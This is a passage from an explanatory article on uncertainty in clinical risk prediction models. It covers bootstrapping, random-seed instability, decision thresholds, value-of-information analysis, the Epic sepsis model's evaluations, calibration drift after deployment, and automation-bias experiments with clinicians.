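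*Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy* (Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues, 2023) trained six algorithms on 5,909 women with ovarian tumours and tested them on 3,199 later patients. The AUC for telling benign from malignant tumours was 0.89 to 0.92, yet for 29% of the women the six models' highest and lowest estimated probabilities of a benign tumour were at least 20 percentage points apart. At the 10% threshold for referral, a neural network and a badly calibrated support vector machine disagreed about 30% of patients, the most of any pair. The lowest disagreement, 3%, was between two better-calibrated models, a neural network and XGBoost, which is based on decision trees.

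### Bootstrapping the training patients

All of these models also depend on which patients happened to be in the training data. Bootstrapping estimates how much. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, recommend the following steps for a model built on n patients:

1. Draw n patients at random from the training data, returning each one before the next draw. Some patients will appear several times and about 37% not at all.
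2. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step of the original work, including any selection of predictors.
3. Use the new model to predict the risk of each original patient.
4. Repeat the whole process at least 200 times.
5. For each patient, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the predictions.

The redrawn samples stand in for the other groups of patients whom the researchers might have recruited from the same population.

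Their example uses GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which 2,851 of 40,830 patients died within 30 days. They built one logistic regression with eight predictors from all the patients and another from a random 500, of whom 35 had died. The model built from 500 patients looked slightly better, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.80. But for a patient with a predicted risk of 0.2, the bootstrap models from the small sample gave risks from about 0 to 0.8, while those from the full data gave risks from 0.15 to 0.25.

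Riley and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 10,000 bootstrap models. The 500-patient model estimated one patient's risk of death at 0.24, with a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.58, so the patient could be at fairly low risk or more likely than not to die.

This was hard to see from the AUC. When the researchers applied the bootstrap models from the small sample to the 500 patients, 95% of the AUCs fell between 0.77 and 0.82. Yet some patients with a predicted risk of 20% had a 15–20% chance of falling below a 10% threshold in another model. The number of deaths matters as well as the number of patients. The small sample had about four deaths per predictor, compared with 356 in the full data and a minimum of seven under the researchers' own criteria.

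Retraining a large neural network 200 times for bootstrapping takes a lot of computation. Bootstrapping also can't correct a miscalibrated model, since the interval will surround the wrong risks. And because it resamples the same patients, it can't show how the model would have differed if it had been trained on another hospital's data.

### Sample, algorithm and random seed

When researchers bootstrap a neural network and let the seed change each time, the spread in its predictions reflects both the sample and the seed. Miller and Blume (2026) separated these effects in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, using simulated patients with known true risks. They trained each model 100 times on new samples, then 100 times on one fixed sample with different seeds. All the models had similar accuracy, between 72% and 74%. The table gives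 the width of the middle 95% of predictions, in percentage points, for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

| Model | New samples, 500 patients | New seeds, 500 patients | New samples, 5,000 patients | New seeds, 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

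With 500 patients, the effect of the random seed was about 28% as large as that of a new sample, by Miller and Blume's figures, and with 5,000 it was 54% to 60% as large, though they call the two effects comparable. Adding patients reduced the effect of the sample faster than the effect of the seed, so the seed accounts for a larger share of the instability in larger datasets.

The seed had no effect on ordinary logistic regression because its loss has a single lowest point, which a standard solver finds every time. When the researchers instead trained logistic regression with stochastic gradient descent, the random-order method normally used for neural networks, its predicted risks varied by 10.5 points across seeds with 5,000 patients. Neither network's risks varied as much, so much of the seed's effect comes from the training method rather than the network's layers.

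A patient's predicted risk can be unstable without changing the decision. Miller and Blume also used the GUSTO-I data, where the networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression. But they varied most for high-risk patients, whose predicted risks were well above the 7% threshold, so much of that variation would not have changed the decision.

The random seed matters more when a hospital can help only the highest-risk patients. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) predicted emergency admissions from Stanford's records of 1.58 million people. They trained each network ten times with different seeds and recalibrated its scores. Recalibration adjusts scores without reordering patients, so the lists of highest-risk patients still differed from run to run, and short lists differed more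 than long ones. For diabetes admissions, the average rank correlation between two runs (1 means an identical order) was 0.59 for the networks and 0.91 for logistic regression, but for chronic lung disease the networks were slightly more consistent, at 0.95 against 0.93.

With medical images, the effect of the seed varies widely from task to task. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each combination of dataset and design, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which at least one of the 50 networks disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

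Larger networks were not necessarily less stable. On breast ultrasound, Lockfisch and colleagues found that a larger version of one design raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the networks agreed more often. Where extra size didn't improve accuracy, agreement hardly changed. Miller and Blume found their larger network less stable, but it was no more accurate than the smaller one, so the two studies don't conflict. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, though, because all 50 of Lockfisch and colleagues' networks got some of the same images wrong.

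More training data does little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from developers' choices. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, using 100 training samples for each of 594 combinations of algorithm, other modelling choices, measurement definitions, and hospital. They then applied every model to the same 100 patients. When only the training sample varied, the range covering 95% of a patient's predicted risks fell from an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients to 4 with 10,000. When the combination varied too, the average fell only from 46 to 39.

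Not all of those 39 points come from disagreement between equally good models. Some of the models trained on 10,000 patients were badly calibrated, and their AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. The total also includes differences between hospitals in Leuven, Rome and Malmö, so the algorithm doesn't account for all of it. The 39 points still show that an interval based on the sample alone, like the CRASH calculator's, can be far too narrow.

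### Does a patient have one true risk?

Whether an individual patient has a correct risk is disputed. Barreñada and colleagues object that each person belongs to countless groups with different risks. This objection dates back to the logician John Venn in 1866, and philosophers call it the reference class problem.

Stern describes two scores for predicting death in intensive care, APACHE II and MPM II, which had similar calibration and discrimination in 11,320 patients. Their predictions differed by only 1 percentage point on average, but by more than 20 points for 19.8% of the patients. One score uses 12 risk factors and the other 13, and they share only three: coma, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and blood oxygen. Both of a patient's risks may therefore be right, just as risks estimated with and without the results of a CT scan can both be right.

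However, some differences between models with different predictors are ordinary errors. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, researchers rebuilt the British QRISK model of ten-year cardiovascular risk using 3.8 million patients, then added more risk factors, region and the trend over time, and changed how they handled missing data. Women whose original risk was 9–10% had risks from 4.4% to 16.3% in the final model, although the models ranked patients about equally well. Adding the trend over time changed the risks most, because the rate of disease was falling by about 4% a year. A model that leaves out such a fall will overestimate the risk of today's patients, whichever group they belong to.

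*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) compares two ways of defining a person's risk. The first assigns each member of a group the group's observed rate, but there is no fully satisfactory way to choose the group. The second starts with individual risks and derives what they imply about frequencies in groups. If the risks must match the frequencies in every group that the available information can define, each person's risk has essentially one possible value. That value depends on the information available, and usually nobody can calculate it.

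*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. It discusses the philosopher Alan Hájek's example of John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption. Statisticians may be unable to give his probability of living to 61 in the abstract, but they can give the probability for someone with those characteristics. On this view, the question "What is this patient's risk?" is incomplete until someone specifies which facts to take into account.

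The dispute matters less when models use the same facts. Dusenberry's 200 networks used the same records, and the five thrombosis models used the same six predictors. The risk given a set of facts has one value, so if two models use the same facts and give different risks, at least one is wrong, but it is hard to find out which. With six simple predictors, researchers can find many similar patients and count how many had a clot. They can't do this for an intensive-care record full of laboratory results and notes, because it is practically unique. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that individual outcomes occur only once, and that nobody can measure an individual probability directly.

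Researchers can test disagreements between networks by comparing their predictions with outcomes across a group of patients. Suppose one network gives 400 patients an average risk of death of 45%, and another gives them 20%. If 120 of them (30%) die, both networks are wrong about this group, even if each is well calibrated across all patients. This test needs many patients about whom the networks disagree in the same direction, so it can't determine the risk of one unusual patient. For that patient, doctors have only the spread of predictions as a warning, which may or may not justify changing the treatment.

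## If the average risk decides the treatment, why does its uncertainty matter?

When a doctor can only treat or not treat, the better choice on average depends only on the patient's mean risk, not on the spread of possible risks. This follows from a short calculation, and it is a serious objection to uncertainty intervals.

Let B and H be the benefit and harm of treatment, as in the ovarian tumour example. At a known risk q, treating is worth qB − (1 − q)H more than not treating, which equals q(B + H) − H. Now suppose that the risk is uncertain, and may be q₁ with probability w₁, q₂ with probability w₂, and so on. The expected value of treating is the weighted average:

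Σᵢ wᵢ [qᵢ(B + H) − H] = q̄(B + H) − H

where q̄ = Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ is the mean risk. The spread drops out because the value of treating rises in a straight line with the risk. Treating is better whenever q̄ exceeds H / (B + H), which is the decision threshold t. For the 54-year-old with a head injury, a mean risk of 0.59 would therefore lead to the same choice with the narrow interval as with the wide one.

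In *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, Steyerberg (2026) leaves open for further research whether uncertainty about a risk can change the best decision, perhaps because the losses are asymmetric. Asymmetry alone cannot make uncertainty change the decision, because the calculation holds for any B and H. But the calculation assumes that the doctor has only two options and that the developers have worked out q̄ correctly.

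### The positions for and against intervals

Riley and colleagues (2025) cite two works that argue against showing intervals: a 2011 article by the biostatistician Michael Kattan, *Doc, what are my chances?*, and a 2021 textbook by Gerds and Kattan, *Medical Risk Prediction Models*. Gerds and Kattan complain that many clinicians and statisticians "adamantly demand" confidence intervals around predicted probabilities, and say these intervals are of limited use mainly because they are hard to interpret. Riley and colleagues explain that a single risk already expresses doubt about the outcome, and a range around it adds a second uncertainty that is harder to explain to a patient.

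Kattan has sometimes included the range. Kattan's slides *Technology and Medical Decision Making* reproduce a 1998 chart for predicting prostate cancer recurrence, with instructions for doctors to quote a range of 10 percentage points either side of the prediction. Every patient got the same range, so it could not show which predictions were less certain. Kattan also argues in the slides that a model only has to be better than the alternatives. In one comparison, a model ranked patients better than all 24 clinicians tested, with a concordance index (a measure equivalent to the AUC for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.81 against 0.47 to 0.75. A doctor who sees a wide interval and falls back on personal judgement may therefore do worse.

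Banerji and colleagues take the other side in a 2023 article titled *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*. Kompa and colleagues want models to flag doubtful cases so that doctors can collect more data or seek "additional human expertise". They compare most medical models to a hurricane forecast that gives only the most likely point of landfall, without the usual cone of other possible points. The comparison fits a model that outputs only a diagnosis better than one that outputs a risk.

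Riley and colleagues recommend reporting a model's uncertainty "even when single point estimates are intended to guide clinical decision making". They do not want doctors to show it to every patient by default, although the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to be told. This is compatible with the calculation above, because they want the interval mainly for other purposes, such as judging whether a model is fit to use.

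### Averaging can move a risk across the threshold

One of Riley and colleagues' arguments does concern the treatment decision. A man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05, and a logistic regression estimates it at 0.051. When they bootstrapped the model, the mean of his predicted risks was 0.047 and the median 0.043, both below his threshold, so on average he would do better without the biopsy.

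The mean can differ from the model's original estimate because the sigmoid is curved. If z is equally likely to be −4 or −2, the two risks are 0.018 and 0.119, with a mean of 0.069. The average z of −3 gives a risk of only 0.047, so the curve raises the mean at low risks. The man's estimate still went down, so the bootstrap models must have tended to give him a lower z than the original model did. Riley and colleagues consider the bootstrap mean more accurate, but that may not always hold, since each bootstrap sample leaves out some of the original patients and a model built from it may overfit more.

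The stakes in such a case are small. Analysts usually measure them as net benefit, in units of B. A treated patient with the disease counts as 1, a treated patient without it counts as −t / (1 − t), and an untreated patient counts as 0. Treating at a risk q then has an expected net benefit of

q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t) = (q − t) / (1 − t)

At a risk of 0.047 and a threshold of 0.05, a biopsy has a net benefit of −0.003. If 1,000 such men had biopsies, the net loss would equal the benefit of finding about three cancers. Riley and colleagues expect averaging to change the decision mostly for patients whose risk is close to the threshold and has heavily skewed uncertainty. The developers could do the averaging in advance and display 0.047 with no interval, so the example supports calculating the uncertainty but not necessarily showing it.

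### When the doctor can find out more

The calculation changes once a doctor has a third option, such as ordering a test before deciding. Two invented patients, Anna and Beth, each have a mean risk of 0.06, and the treatment threshold is 0.05. Anna's risk is known to be 0.06. Beth has an 80% chance of a risk of 0.01 and a 20% chance of a risk of 0.26.

| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 0.060 | 0.060 |
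| Net benefit of treating now | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Expected net benefit if the doctor first learns the true risk | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Value of learning the true risk | 0 | 0.034 |

If the doctor has to decide today, both should have the treatment. Learning Anna's true risk would not change that decision. If Beth's true risk turned out to be 0.01, the doctor would not treat her, and would avoid an expected loss of 0.042. There is an 80% chance that her risk is 0.01, so learning it is worth 0.8 × 0.042, or about 0.034.

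Among 1,000 patients like Beth, treating everyone means treating 60 with the disease and 940 without it. Treating only the 200 at high risk misses 8 cases but spares 792 people an unnecessary treatment. At this threshold, 19 unnecessary treatments do as much harm as one missed case, so sparing 792 people prevents as much harm as catching about 42 cases. Subtracting the 8 missed cases leaves a net gain equivalent to catching about 34 more cases.

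A test that revealed Beth's risk would be worth ordering if its cost and harm totaled less than 0.034, about 64% of the harm of one unnecessary treatment. If the test misclassified 10% of patients at each risk level, it would still be worth about 0.026.

Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the threshold, and seeking more information if the split is inconclusive. But patients with the same split can benefit from more information by very different amounts. A third patient might have an 80% chance of a risk of 0.045 and a 20% chance of a risk of 0.12. Like Beth, she has a mean risk of 0.06 and 80% of her distribution below the threshold. But learning her true risk is worth only 0.004, an eighth as much as for Beth, because treating her unnecessarily at a risk of 0.045 does little harm on average.

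A test's value also depends on what it reveals. Beth's uncertainty is epistemic, so more training patients or a better model could reduce it. A new blood test, like the CT scan in the CRASH model, changes the risk itself. It might divide patients like Anna into groups with risks of 0.01 and 0.26, and would then be worth 0.034 for her too, however narrow her interval. A test that showed for certain whether the disease was present would be worth about 0.049 for either woman. A wide bootstrap interval is therefore a reason to seek a better risk estimate, but it does not by itself show which patients would gain most from another test.

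### What uncertainty costs across all patients

Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, extended this reasoning from single patients to whole models. Their measure is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

EVPI = E[net benefit of acting on the correct risks] − max(0, E[net benefit of the model], E[net benefit of treating everyone])

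Here E means the average over the uncertainty, 0 is the net benefit of treating nobody, and the correct risk is the average risk among all people with the same recorded predictors. Nobody knows the correct risks, so the researchers bootstrap the training patients, fit a new model to each sample, and calculate the net benefit of every option as if that model's risks were correct. They then average the results.

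They tried this on 1,000 randomly chosen patients from GUSTO-I, the heart attack trial, supposing that doctors would treat more aggressively above a 2% risk of death within 30 days. Treating everyone had a net benefit of 0.0478, following the model 0.0484, and following the correct risks 0.0489. Per 10,000 patients, the model thus gained the equivalent of 6 correctly treated patients over treating everyone, and perfect information would have gained 5 more. Uncertainty cost almost as much as the model was worth. (Both figures are small because treating everyone is already nearly the best policy at so low a threshold.)

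The benefit lost by using a model's risks instead of the correct ones depended strongly on the amount of data. With all 40,830 patients, the correct risks would have gained only 0.4% more than the model did. With 250 patients, the typical model had no expected advantage over treating everyone or treating nobody, although the correct risks would have had one.

The method is less reliable for neural networks because it assumes that the model's form is right and only its weights are uncertain. Sadatsafavi and colleagues advise caution with machine learning models for this reason. The method also doesn't account for differences between the hospital that supplied the data and the one that uses the model.

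### Judging the evidence behind a model

Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision curve analysis* that hospitals and regulators who have to decide whether to adopt a model should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, even when the evidence is thin. Similarly, a traveller who has to catch a train should take a bus that arrives on time in 70% of cases over one that does so in 67%, even if the difference is not statistically significant. The traveller can collect more data afterwards for the next trip.

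A hypothetical study shows what would happen if researchers insisted on statistical significance. In it, a well-calibrated model for high-grade prostate cancer, tested on 600 men, had a net benefit of 0.1674 at a 10% threshold, compared with 0.1574 for giving every man a biopsy. The difference is equivalent to 9 fewer biopsies per 100 men with no extra missed cancers, but its confidence interval just included zero. A study with a reasonable chance of showing significance would need four or five times as many men at that threshold and about 12,000 at 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 would be too few. Meanwhile, doctors would continue to order biopsies that using the model could have avoided.

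Vickers and colleagues instead use the uncertainty to decide whether more research is needed. They suggest calculating the probability that the model is the best of the available strategies. If this probability is close to 1, there is little doubt about the model's value. If it is just above 0.5, doctors should still use the model for now, but researchers should test it further.

This advice to adopt first and study later assumes that a hospital can easily reverse its decision and is indifferent to risk. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that it is expensive to write a model into guidelines and electronic records and then withdraw it, and that patients and doctors are on average averse to risk. These problems are more serious when many patients share the same error. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 patients like Beth and that the same flaw in the model affects them all, so that their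 risks are either all 0.01 or all 0.26. On average 60 will have the disease, but the actual number will be close to either 10 or 260. A hospital that fears one large mistake more than many scattered ones could reasonably wait for better evidence.

Reviewers can also use wide intervals to spot a weak model. Riley and colleagues want reviewers to rate a model as at high risk of bias if its predictions are very uncertain and nobody has tested it well on new patients. They also recommend comparing uncertainty between patient groups. In one study they cite, a model predicted emergency care for cancer patients starting chemotherapy, and its predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other ethnic groups. Reviewers who saw only a good average net benefit would have missed that difference.

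In *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2023), Sadatsafavi, Lee and others estimated the value of further testing. They built a model from the GUSTO-I patients outside the United States and tested it on the American ones. At the 2% threshold, the model's net benefit was 0.0020 higher than that of treating everyone, and the expected loss from uncertainty about which strategy was best was 0.0005. Across all heart attacks in the United States, that loss is equivalent to 400 fewer correctly treated patients a year, or 19,600 more unnecessary treatments.

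No real study provides perfect information, so researchers also calculate the expected gain from a sample of a given size. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (2025) put the value of testing a similar model on 1,000 patients at 0.00101, or about 806 correctly treated patients when scaled to the number of heart attacks in the United States. A sample can't be worth more than perfect information, so the two studies must have started from different evidence.

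In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) use the same quantity to decide how many patients to recruit. They multiply the expected gain by the number of future decisions and subtract the cost of recruitment. For a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital, they found that a study designed around net benefit needed considerably fewer patients than one designed to measure calibration precisely. Finding the best strategy at one threshold takes less data than checking the predictions at every level of risk.

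### Which models belong in the average?

The mean risk in the calculation at the start of this section depends on how much weight each plausible model gets. If one good model gives a patient a risk of 0.03 and another gives 0.09, equal weights produce a mean of 0.06, which is above a treatment threshold of 0.05. If the first model gets three-quarters of the weight, the mean is 0.045 and the patient falls below the threshold. Bootstrapping provides weights for the uncertainty that comes from the sample, but not for the choice between a random forest and a logistic regression, or between data from Leuven and data from Rome.

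In large datasets, these choices affect decisions more often than the sample does. When Barreñada and colleagues varied only the sample of 10,000 patients in their ovarian cancer study, on average 1% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether a woman's risk was above the 10% threshold. When they varied the other choices too, the average rose to 11%.

Standard value-of-information calculations have the same limitation, because they require one precise probability distribution. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) uses a set of distributions instead, and the value of information then depends on the decision rule. One such rule uses both ends of the risk range, without a mean, to minimize the largest possible loss compared with the better choice. For the patient at 0.03 or 0.09, the loss would be 0.021 from wrongly treating and 0.042 from wrongly withholding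 treatment, so treatment is the choice under this rule.

Barreñada and colleagues think a benefit across the whole population is enough to justify using a model, even if an equally useful model would recommend the opposite for a particular patient. But they want doctors to take this uncertainty into account when they discuss treatment options with that patient.

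## What goes wrong when clinicians act on a single number?

Acting on the average risk works only if that risk is correct, and the harm from an error depends on the decision threshold. At a low threshold, an overconfident model does harm when its low scores are too low. For example, the Innsbruck coronary model gave a risk of 5% that should have been about 14%.

At a high threshold, the harm comes from high scores that overstate the risk. Suppose doctors withdrew treatment from head injury patients whenever the predicted risk of death or severe disability reached 90%. With the Innsbruck model's calibration slope of 0.63, a predicted risk between 90% and 97% corresponds to a true risk below 90%. The doctors would withdraw treatment from patients in this range, who should have kept it under the doctors' own rule.

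These calculations show how an overconfident score could hurt patients. To show that a score has actually hurt patients, a study must link it to a clinical decision and link that decision to a patient's outcome. Most studies don't do this. Some count missed cases and false alarms, while others run simulations or give doctors invented cases with wrong advice.

### False reassurance and needless treatment

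A low score does harm only if it stops a doctor from acting. The neural network in the thrombosis study missed about 206 clots, but it was being tested on old records, and no doctor relied on it.

*From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) simulates an intensive care unit that plans its staffing from patients' predicted risks. Multiplying every risk by 0.7 raised the average staff shortage from 16.6 to 30.3 on the simulation's scale, and the 90th-percentile shortage from 28.3 to 59.3. Multiplying every risk by 1.3 cut the average shortage to 14.5 but raised costs by about 24%. Random noise in the risks made almost no difference, probably because errors for individual patients cancel out across the whole unit, but this averaging doesn't help a doctor deciding about one patient.

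Overestimated risks, like those from NICE Framingham, lead to needless treatment. The number of extra men that model would have selected is a calculation from records, not a count of men doctors treated unnecessarily.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use, released a model to predict sepsis. The first version is a penalized logistic regression, not a deep network. It recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital.

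In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, and its calibration was poor. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It identified 183 patients with sepsis (7% of sepsis cases) who had not received antibiotics in time. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would need to check eight flagged patients to find one case.

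Singh attributed the gap mainly to definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but billing codes are too imprecise to be clinically useful.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how timing affected the model's accuracy in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only scores from before staff had ordered any relevant test or treatment. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so part of its apparent accuracy came from detecting what doctors already suspected. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's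 Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes.

A missed case harms a patient only if staff assume that no alert means the patient is safe. In 85% of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so many patients without an alert probably got care anyway. The model missed 67% of cases, but nobody in these studies measured how many patients were harmed as a result.

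Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, so it isn't a deep network either. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own patients. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. But in August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version.

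The same score means different things in different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. With those settings, a score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, so a doctor who moved between them could easily misread it.

The score is also not a percentage risk, although it runs from 0 to 100. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) say so in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, which tests the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in and around Boston. When they compared the rescaled scores with observed frequencies, the expected calibration error was 0.05. Only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis, so a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a smaller error, 0.029.

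Wong and colleagues call for research on the second version's effect on deaths, which they did not set out to measure. Even if researchers found harm, the result would be weak evidence about deep learning, because neither version is a neural network.

### Alarms that staff may learn to ignore

At the setting that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis. Staff don't see just one alert per patient, though, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared false alerts with true ones across 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. There were 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted by patient, and 24 when they checked the score hour by hour and counted an alert as true only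 if sepsis followed within eight hours.

A well-calibrated model should raise many false alarms when the condition is rare and the response takes little effort, so frequent false alarms don't prove that a score is miscalibrated. For example, if a nurse does a quick check whenever the predicted risk is at least 5%, that threshold allows up to 19 unnecessary checks for each true case. Six false alerts per true alert is well within that limit, but 24 exceeds it.

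Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They suggest that patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, and that the mute then blocks a later, correct alert.

These studies include counts of false alerts, but only an argument that staff come to ignore them. Tuttle and colleagues ran the model silently, so no doctor saw an alert. Wong and colleagues studied hospitals where the alerts were live, but counted alerts and sepsis cases without recording how staff responded to each alert.

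### Calibration that drifts after deployment

Many models are probably miscalibrated before any doctor uses them. Riley and colleagues cite a review of 606 models for predicting the course of Covid-19, which rated 545 (90%) at high risk of bias. The reported accuracy of those 545 models is therefore likely to be too optimistic, and their predicted risks are likely to be poorly calibrated. The rating is based on how researchers built and tested the models, so it doesn't show that every one of them gave wrong risks or that any harmed a patient.

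A well-calibrated model can also get worse without anyone changing it. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large health care organization for 18 to 24 months after deployment. All four had a calibration slope close to 1 when the organization validated them.

| System | AUC at validation | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope at validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
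|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 30-day outcome, from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, the AUC of the deterioration and sepsis systems barely changed, but their predicted risks became noticeably too extreme. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have been late to notice this problem. The sepsis system's predicted risks also became too high overall, requiring a correction of −0.41 on the scale of z. If that correction and the slope of 0.69 come from the same fit, a predicted risk of 90% corresponded to an actual risk of about 75%, and a predicted risk of 5% to about 8%.

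Some of the apparent overestimation could be due to successful treatment. If the ward team treats a flagged patient and prevents the deterioration, the patient is counted as high risk but never deteriorates. Kopanitsa's study couldn't separate this effect from a real loss of accuracy, and it followed patients' outcomes only as far as needed to check the predictions.

The falling slopes were associated more with changes in how data reached the models than with changes in the patients. In the two systems used in acute care, recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and nurses' records were increasingly missing. These are associations in one organization, but they are useful because a hospital can see missing inputs immediately, whereas it may have to wait weeks for the outcomes it needs to check calibration.

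Over longer periods the errors can become large. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes models, including neural networks, that researchers built to predict kidney injury from the records of US veterans' hospitals in 2003. Their AUC stayed around 0.75 up to 2012, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, had a similar problem in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average mortality of 5.6% when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the prediction had risen to 7.6%, while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. A surgeon who trusted the later predictions might have advised a patient against an operation that was worth the risk, although the comparison doesn't show whether this happened.

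*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift, in which all predicted risks become too high or too low together, from structural drift, in which the predictors' weights no longer fit. In its data from Polish intensive care units, the calibration slopes stayed near 1 and only the overall level shifted, even though many risk factors changed in importance. The four systems in Kopanitsa's study had falling slopes in addition to a shift in level, so adjusting the level alone would not have been enough.

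*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* reports a more dramatic figure for deep learning, though from only 210 training patients. The network's ECE rose from 0.058 in cross-validation to 0.353 on patients from 2024. The researchers calculated that a recalibrated version would avoid about 26 unnecessary days of isolation per 100 intensive care admissions at a 20% threshold. They reported an ECE of about zero after recalibration, which suggests they recalibrated and tested the network on the same patients, so the estimated benefit is probably too high.

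Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the Epic model over nearly six months, but they tracked only how well it ranked patients by risk and identified sepsis cases each week. Kopanitsa's results suggest that calibration could have worsened in that time without affecting those measures.

### Following a wrong number

A wrong score does more damage if doctors give up a correct judgement to follow it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Several experiments have measured how much it lowers the accuracy of doctors' answers, but they used test cases, so no patient's care depended on the result.

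*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested the effect of a single percentage more directly. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation of it. Half of the time, they deliberately supplied a wrong risk, 33 to 80 percentage points away from the correct one. The residents then chose the next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

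| Readers | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written cases, junior residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written cases, senior residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The junior residents made both kinds of mistake. Falsely low risk estimates wrongly reassured them, and their accuracy on malignant cases fell from 92% to 48%. Falsely high estimates lowered their accuracy on benign cases from 76% to 48%, presumably because many chose follow-up or a biopsy that the patient didn't need. Each percentage is based on only 25 answers. The senior residents hardly changed their decisions and had little confidence in the wrong estimates, but the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were clearly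 misled.

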